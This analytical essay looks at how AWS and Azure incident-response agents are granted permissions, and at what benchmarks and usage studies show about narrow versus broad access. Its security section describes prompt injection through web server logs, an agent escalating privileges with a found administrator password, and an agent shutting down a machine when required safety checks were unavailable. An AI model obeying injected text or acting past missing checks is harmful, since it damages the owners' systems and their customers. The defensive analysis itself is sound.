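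AWS needed several attempts to decide what the agent should read. In *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, Takayama (2026) traced the default policy through nine versions between late March and early July. Nearly every change added access, such as to security findings and records of network connections. Some additions may have accompanied new features, but AWS knows its own services better than any customer does, and it still had to revise its first list. In August, according to AWS's *What's new*, the company began letting owners add any permission in its general read-only policy.

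Reading data can also require limited permission to write. Takayama asked the agent to count the events in an activity log. It found the right table and scanned about 6.25 gigabytes, but the query failed because the query service saves results to a file and the agent wasn't allowed to write one. Permission to write to a single results folder would have solved the problem without letting the agent alter anything that customers use.

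Microsoft's competing product is Azure SRE Agent, named for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that the agent starts with no access. The owner assigns it resource groups (collections of related cloud resources) and chooses either a Reader or a Privileged access level.

A Reader agent can view the resources, logs and measurements in its resource groups. It can also close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription, the larger unit that contains the groups, so it has some power over how its owner learns of problems. The owner can remove the agent's access to a whole resource group, but can't remove single permissions.

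Microsoft's engineers had reasons to want the agent to read widely. In March 2026, Microsoft credited a large improvement in the agent's performance to letting it find context as an investigation unfolded, rather than to better playbooks (written instructions for handling known problems). This fits the sceptics' account of debugging, but the company was describing its own product and didn't isolate the effect of access.

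### What happens when the agent wants to change something

AWS did not let its agent change customers' systems until August 2026, and the feature is off by default. The standard policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), sets the maximum permissions and allows almost every operation except those on services that manage identities and accounts. The agent never holds all these permissions at once. A person must approve each operation, and AWS then issues temporary credentials for that operation on the resources involved. The agent won't delete resources even if its owner approves, and it won't alter the boundaries that constrain it. AWS's design is therefore close to the middle view, with broad maximum permissions and access granted only when needed.

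In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (2026), Takayama staged two faults to test whether an agent could repair them. In one, a missing firewall rule cut off a database. The agent planned a repair but couldn't carry it out, because AWS's list of supported operations didn't include adding such a rule. In the other, a network route was missing. The agent asked permission to add it, Takayama approved, and the application recovered. Two trials are too few to give a success rate, but the first shows that narrow write access can stop an agent after it has done most of the work, leaving a person to make the change by hand.

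In Review mode, Azure SRE Agent proposes changes to the infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve them. In Autonomous mode, it makes them immediately. Microsoft recommends Review for production systems, but new incident response plans use Autonomous mode by default. Microsoft states that the agent can run anything available through Azure's command-line tool. Its engineers say that in their own production use, every change needs approval and deletions are blocked.

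The two products also handle missing access differently. The Azure agent asks an administrator to let it use their permissions. For a single operation, it loses those permissions when the operation ends. But during a "deep investigation", it keeps using them for every operation until the task is finished, according to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*. An administrator who agrees to unblock one command may therefore be authorizing steps that nobody has proposed yet.

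The AWS agent builds a map of the customer's systems, which may include resources the agent can't open. The 9/11 Commission objected to "need to know" because people can't ask for records they don't know exist. The map partly answers that objection, since an agent that sees a locked database on it can at least report that it couldn't look there. Since December 2026, AWS has also let teams connect their agents while keeping their access separate. If one team's findings point to something outside its access, the team can escalate the incident to a lead team, which can bring in others.

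### How engineers get emergency access

Companies have had to solve the same problem for human engineers. As Microsoft observes, nobody gives an operator full control of a system in return for a promise to be careful. Companies often give engineers extra permissions temporarily, when they need them, which is a form of just-in-time access. The Azure agent's borrowed permissions are a version of this.

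Another approach is to stop engineers from changing the live system directly. The engineer proposes a change to the code or settings, a colleague reviews it, and an automated pipeline applies it. AWS has demonstrated this with an incident agent that passes a repair plan to a coding agent. The coding agent edits the code and opens a pull request, and a person's approval triggers the release. The incident agent can do this without permission to change the live system. This approach doesn't work if the pipeline itself has failed, and it may be too slow if a fault is preventing customers from paying.

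For such cases, organisations keep emergency "break-glass" access like the hospitals'. This arrangement transfers least well to agents because it relies on people expecting to answer for what they did, and an agent has no job to lose. Even with people, its use can become routine, as seen in the hospital's logs. An agent making hundreds of tool calls could reach that point much faster.

If an agent has neither a break-glass option nor standing power to act, an incident at three in the morning has to wait until someone wakes up. The owner could allow a few reversible actions in advance, such as restarting a particular service or undoing its latest release.

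Microsoft is working on a more flexible version. A separate guard would score each proposed action on what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current and corroborated. Low-risk actions would go ahead and the rest would wait. The engineers say this is the least settled part of their design. They had already seen the agent use its permission to shut down a machine at the wrong time. Some of the required safety checks had become unavailable, but the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe.

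### What the benchmarks measure

OpenRCA tests whether agents can diagnose failures by reading alone. The agents get recorded logs, measurements and traces (records of a request's path through a system), and must name the faulty component, the reason for the fault and the time it began. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the original benchmark had 335 real failures and 68 gigabytes of data, and that the best model solved about 11% of the failures. That score comes from an older generation of models.

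*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports two reasons the OpenRCA agent failed: it often didn't examine all the available files, and it tended to settle on the first anomaly it found. The agent already had permission to read every file, so wider access would not have fixed either problem.

AWS has reported a much higher success rate, with its agent finding the root cause in 86% of more than 1,000 internal incidents, according to a summary on DEV Community of a 2025 company talk. The agent could not change customers' resources until months later. AWS was promoting the product and tested it on its own systems, and the summary doesn't explain what counted as success. Even so, this result is the most direct support for the view that diagnosis is mainly observation.

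SREGym gives agents far more power. On a live test system, they can read logs, measurements and traces, and run any command in kubectl, the tool that controls the container manager Kubernetes. An agent submits a diagnosis, then tries to repair the system. Clark and colleagues tested several pairings of agents with models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded. Across the pairings, the rate of correct diagnosis ranged from 38.1% to 72.6%, and the rate of successful repair from 40.4% to 78.5%.

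The best repair rate is higher than the best diagnosis rate, so at least one pairing must have repaired some failures without diagnosing them correctly. This is a problem for narrow write access, because if an owner grants only the change that the agent's diagnosis calls for, a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong grant and the agent can't find the repair by chance. An owner might accept that loss, since a repair that nobody understands may not last, but customers waiting for the service to return might not accept it.

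*SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents under conditions closer to a working day. Faults overlap and are reported by noisy alerts, and some come from changes to the code or settings. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located the faults, but as the load grew they rarely repaired them in time. Waiting for approvals would therefore delay repair, the stage where these agents were already weakest.

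We can't tell from these scores how much the power to change things contributed. OpenRCA and SREGym use different incidents and different scoring, so the difference between their scores is meaningless. Boundary-Bench let agents read everything while limiting their changes, but its tasks were not live incidents. A fair test would run the SREGym incidents twice with the same agents, once unchanged and once with kubectl limited to reading until the agent had submitted a diagnosis and received permission for a specific change.

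### Faults that reading may not settle

Some failures are hard to explain without disturbing the system. SREGym includes one in a hotel-booking application whose services wait only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retry up to 30 times. The benchmark sends 3,000 requests a second and then briefly overloads the processor. Requests time out, every service retries at once, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the original disturbance ends.

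An agent that arrives after the triggering event has ended can still read the timeout and retry settings, and an experienced engineer might recognise the pattern. But a busy system has many settings that look suspicious, and the quickest way to test whether retries are sustaining the failure may be to reduce them and see if the system recovers. In that case, the agent has to change the live system before anyone is sure of the cause.

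Two faults at once create a similar difficulty. Clark and colleagues found that agents facing compound failures tend to draw partial conclusions. An obvious way to find the second fault is to repair the first and check what still fails, but that requires a second round of access.

None of this requires broad power to change things. The agent could ask to reduce the retries on one service for five minutes, and the harness could restore the old value afterwards. The envelope would list reversible experiments like this, and the agent would hold permission for one at a time. These experiments are hard to approve because Microsoft's proposed guard would require good evidence before allowing a change, and the purpose of an experiment is to get that evidence. An approver would have to judge how much harm the experiment could do if the agent's theory were wrong, rather than whether the theory is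 right.

### Why broad reading is not harmless

Logs and settings often contain passwords, keys and personal details. AWS warns that its agent doesn't filter personal information out of its summaries, and advises customers to remove such information from logs before storing them. Microsoft's engineers report that their agent once found a customer's credential in a repository, repeated it in its written findings, and saved a copy in its memory with a reminder not to use it. The credential was then in places nobody would think to check when changing passwords.

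An agent with read-only access can also gain the power to make changes it wasn't authorised to make, if it finds an administrator's password and the network lets it log in. Microsoft now keeps the agent's own working credentials outside its sandbox. A program at the boundary adds them to approved requests, each for one destination and one use. The company is also piloting a filter that removes secrets from the material the agent reads before the model sees them, though it can only remove those it recognises.

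Outsiders can write some of what an incident agent reads. A web server's log, for instance, usually records text sent by each visitor's browser, so a visitor could put an instruction there. AWS lists logs and resource tags among the data its agent reads. It tells customers to make sure that only trustworthy people can alter such sources, which is difficult for a public website.

Parkinson and colleagues forbid an agent from combining access to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or send data out. Broad reading gives an agent the first two. An owner who relies on narrow write access has to limit what the agent can send as strictly as what it can change, because an agent can leak a customer database without altering any records.

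The products differ in how they restrict outbound connections. By default, the sandbox in which the AWS agent runs code can reach only AWS's own services. Azure SRE Agent's outbound network access is unrestricted by default, a setting that Microsoft recommends only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data. However, Microsoft engineers describe a redesigned sandbox that blocks outside connections unless someone has allowed them. Azure SRE Agent's review mode requires approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send emails and Teams messages and query outside sources without approval, unless the owner adds separate controls.

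Owners can at least let an agent read widely without giving it access to the systems that serve customers. AWS re:Post's *Deploying AWS DevOps Agent in Multi-Account Enterprise Environments* recommends connecting the agent to a central, typically read-only archive of activity logs from the whole organisation. The agent can then trace events across every account without entering each one. This lowers the risk of damage, but it also puts the data an attacker would want to steal in one place.

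### Experimenting on a copy

An agent with a copy of the system could try any change, including ones nobody would allow on the original. SREGym is built this way, and it can reproduce failures as difficult as the retry storm. But its designers knew the cause of each failure before they reproduced it, while an owner in the middle of an incident has to copy the right conditions without knowing which ones matter.

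A copy made from the software alone would probably not reproduce the retry storm, because the hotel application would work normally with little traffic and no sudden strain on the processor. Clark and colleagues similarly criticise earlier benchmarks because most inject a single fault into an otherwise clean system, whereas real systems also have dropped messages, restarting programs and other small disturbances. A software copy also leaves out the failing disk and the payment company's servers.

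It is harder to decide what data to put in the copy. Using real customer records creates a second store of confidential data that the agent can read, but invented records may not include the unusual one that causes the fault.

Copies of the live system are more useful for trying a fix than for finding the cause. Once the agent suspects the retry settings, someone can build a copy with those settings, turn the traffic up to 3,000 requests a second and see whether a lower limit prevents the collapse. The agent can have full control of the copy, then ask the live system's owner for a single change and attach the test result.

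## How much valuable work falls on each side?

Experiments can show that some tasks fit a narrow grant and others don't. But the optimists' claim is about *most* valuable work, so it depends on how common each kind of task is. None of the usage studies, surveys and benchmarks below directly measures the share of valuable work that fits a narrow grant. To measure it, researchers would have to decide what to count, sample real paid jobs, have someone write a grant for each before work began, and record which jobs stayed within it.

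### Tasks, hours and money

In a hypothetical week, an engineer at the online shop with the failing checkout makes 48 routine changes, which take 35 minutes each and always need the same few permissions. The engineer also investigates two outages, which take six hours each. An hour of routine work is worth $100 to the shop. Each outage would have cost the shop $6,000 in lost sales if nobody had found the cause.

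| Measure | Routine changes | Investigations | Share with access known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 48 | 2 | 96% |
| Hours | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| Value to the shop | $2,800 | $12,000 | 19% |

The same week could support an optimistic answer based on the first row or a sceptical one based on the last. The pattern could be reversed in another department. Payroll, for example, is routine, but a company that failed to run it would soon be in serious trouble.

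The count also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. By the time the engineer repairs an outage, the permission needed for the repair is easy to name. Someone who logged each diagnosis and repair as separate tasks would therefore find more tasks with known access in the same week.

Real data on scientists also give different results depending on the measure. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, but only an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. Scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. Gathering data probably also involves more sources that nobody could name at the start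 than analyzing it does.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found a different pattern, with reading and writing making up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. They also warn that speeding up some tasks may do little for science overall if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Similarly, if an agent can do nine tenths of a project under a narrow grant of access, but the last tenth holds up everything else, the grant is worth less than nine tenths of the project.

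### What people ask agents to do

The June 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations by what they produce. In Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work, 17% of conversations produced explanations, 15% documents and reports, and 11% guidance (Anthropic, 2026). Most of these conversations probably need little access beyond what the user types or attaches, so a simple count would favour the optimists.

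However, a person who attaches three files to a conversation has already decided which files matter. Usage data cover the work that people managed to package this way, but not the work they never brought to the agent because the material was scattered or nobody knew where it was. The data also include a lot of unpaid activity, since around 35% of weekday conversations are personal.

The index also rates, from 1 to 5, how much users leave to Claude's judgment. Claude Code scores 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork. The median Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth on the other products. But the amount of judgment left to an agent doesn't reliably show how much access it needs. An agent building a website from scratch makes hundreds of choices but needs little more than an empty folder. An agent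 looking for one wrong setting may need read access to a dozen systems.

Pay is also a poor guide to how much access work needs. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third, so more valuable work tends to take more computing. But the extra tokens could come from searching unfamiliar systems or from writing a longer report, and the index doesn't separate the two.

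Diagnostic work is common among programmers. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's own engineers and researchers reported that they used Claude most often for fixing code errors and learning about the codebase. In the June index, debugging the connections between programs is among the Claude Code uses that fall most at weekends, which suggests that people do it for their jobs. Much of this debugging may stay inside one repository, though, where a single permission to read files covers the whole search. Least privilege is harder to apply when the search spreads across systems, and neither source measures how often that happens.

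### Agents that companies already use

Companies have mostly used agents for jobs with fixed steps. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 systems in use or on trial. In 68% of the systems, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it ran for fewer than five.

In 16 of the 20 case studies, people had laid out the sequence of tasks beforehand. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Several teams also kept access narrow. An agent that helped engineers with incidents had read-only access and reached the live system through an interface that hid most of the details. Another had the same permissions as the employee it was working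 for. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with strict automated tests.

These systems are good evidence that narrowly bounded agents can be worth paying for, but weaker evidence about most work, because the study includes only agents that reached users. A company that tried an agent on open-ended investigations and gave up would not appear in it. The teams also had other reasons for limiting the number of steps, such as difficult problems, unpredictable plans and slow responses. Better models reduce some of those problems, and the teams interviewed in 2025 were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as lasting estimates.

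The interviews also contain some evidence of lost work. In five of the case studies, connecting the agent to older systems with security and compliance requirements limited what it could do or where the team could use it. A benchmark can't measure this kind of loss, because nobody gives the agent the task.

### Valuable tasks that arrive with their files

Two benchmarks from 2025 test AI on work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals then compare a model's result with a human's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and much stronger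 models have followed.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animation, architecture and data analysis. When it came out, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Several generations of models have been released since then.

A GDPval task comes with a request and any reference files it needs, and a Remote Labor Index project comes with a brief and input files. The access an agent needs is therefore easy to define. It may read those files, run programs in a sandbox and save its results in one folder. A high score on either benchmark shows that self-contained pieces of work have real value. Narrow access is unlikely to explain the low early scores on the Remote Labor Index, because the agents already had the files.

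Neither benchmark shows that packaging the tasks with the right files took no effort. The professional who wrote a GDPval task had already done similar work and knew which files mattered, just as anyone can specify exactly what access a repair needed from the record of the finished job. When OpenAI shortened the prompts to give less guidance on where to find things in the files and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. But the files were still attached, so the experiment tested the effect of removing guidance, not access.

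Some newer benchmarks leave more of the packaging to the agent. In Workspace-Bench (Xu et al.), the agent must identify which files are relevant and how they depend on one another. In EntCollabBench, each agent can use only its own department's tools and must work out which department should handle each step. These tests are closer to the sceptics' examples, but their designers chose the mix of tasks, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how often such tasks occur in paid work.

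### What organisations grant in practice

Organisations are loosening their supervision of agents. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said their AI now makes and acts on decisions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

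An agent can act without approval and still have narrow access. Cloudflare's nightly ledger agent, for example, would count towards the 70% but never holds more than five permissions. Most of the survey's respondents thought limiting AI's access was more important than foreseeing every threat. But only a quarter picked explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. About a quarter had also found that an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have seen.

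One explanation is that the work needs broad access. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, whom Zorz quotes, instead says that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has proved useful. He says organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

Nandakumara's explanation partly supports each side. If permissions are hard to define, the sceptics have a point. But reluctance to disturb a working system is a matter of convenience, because whoever removes a permission is blamed if something breaks. Convenience probably also explains the GitHub workflows that had too much access even though their steps were written down.

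Owners could find out which permissions their agents need and which are only convenient by checking which ones the agents use, removing the rest, and seeing what fails. Many owners lack the records to do this. In the survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

### Work that is easy to check

AI is much better at some kinds of work than others, which affects the jobs owners will want to give it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They use "open-ended" for long, messy tasks such as original research, whether or not the access they need is known in advance. In their first tests of such tasks, expert reviewers rejected the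 research papers agents produced.

METR's November results fit this view. Models failed to design useful tests and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards good results and is harder to apply when success is hard to define.

If verifiable tasks were also the ones whose required access can be listed, agents would be strongest where least privilege is easiest to apply. The two groups probably overlap somewhat, because people who build an automatic check for a task often also gather its materials in one place. But a task can have either property without the other.

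| | Access known beforehand | Access depends on what the agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| **Success is easy to check** | Replacing an outdated function call in four hundred files | Getting the failing checkout to work again |
| **Success is hard to check** | Scoring a philosophical argument | Finding out why a company's best engineers keep leaving |

Anyone can see whether the agent has fixed the checkout, but it's impossible to say at the start which of the 18 systems it will have to read. An agent scoring an argument needs only the text, yet models still do worse than people at this task. Kapoor and colleagues' distinction therefore can't replace the missing measurement. It does suggest that better models will increase the pressure for broad access, since owners can easily tell when an agent has fixed an outage.

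### Changing the work to fit the access

Companies can change the share of work that fits narrow access by reorganising that work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. This finding isn't about permissions, but it shows that some companies will redesign jobs when they expect enough in return.

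The online shop's engineers could reorganise in this way by copying every system's logs into one read-only archive, mapping what the checkout depends on, and writing a template for each common fault. An agent could then investigate many outages under an access grant written months earlier. But the engineers would have to update the map whenever they changed the system, and the templates might not cover a fault they hadn't thought of.

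For a single job, the time saved depends mainly on how long the package takes to prepare. If a seven-hour job takes a person one hour to package and another to check, giving it to an agent saves five hours. If finding the right files raises the packaging time to five hours, the saving falls to one. In the checkout outage, finding the right records is nearly the whole job, so a person who packaged it properly would leave the agent almost nothing to do.

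A company could instead leave the package incomplete and let agents ask for what is missing, but employees would then have to spend time answering them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half of their working week. At that six-to-one ratio, if each agent asked for access once an hour and each decision took two minutes, an employee would spend 12 minutes of every hour on requests. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input already causes 80% of delays in Claude sessions.

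Reorganising can also narrow what a company attempts. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed deliberately gave up some capability to keep their agents controllable and reliable. A company that gives agents only well-packaged jobs may do more of those jobs and fewer investigations, because investigations still need expensive people. Its records would then show that nearly all of its agents' work fits narrow access, even if the investigations it no longer did were worth more.
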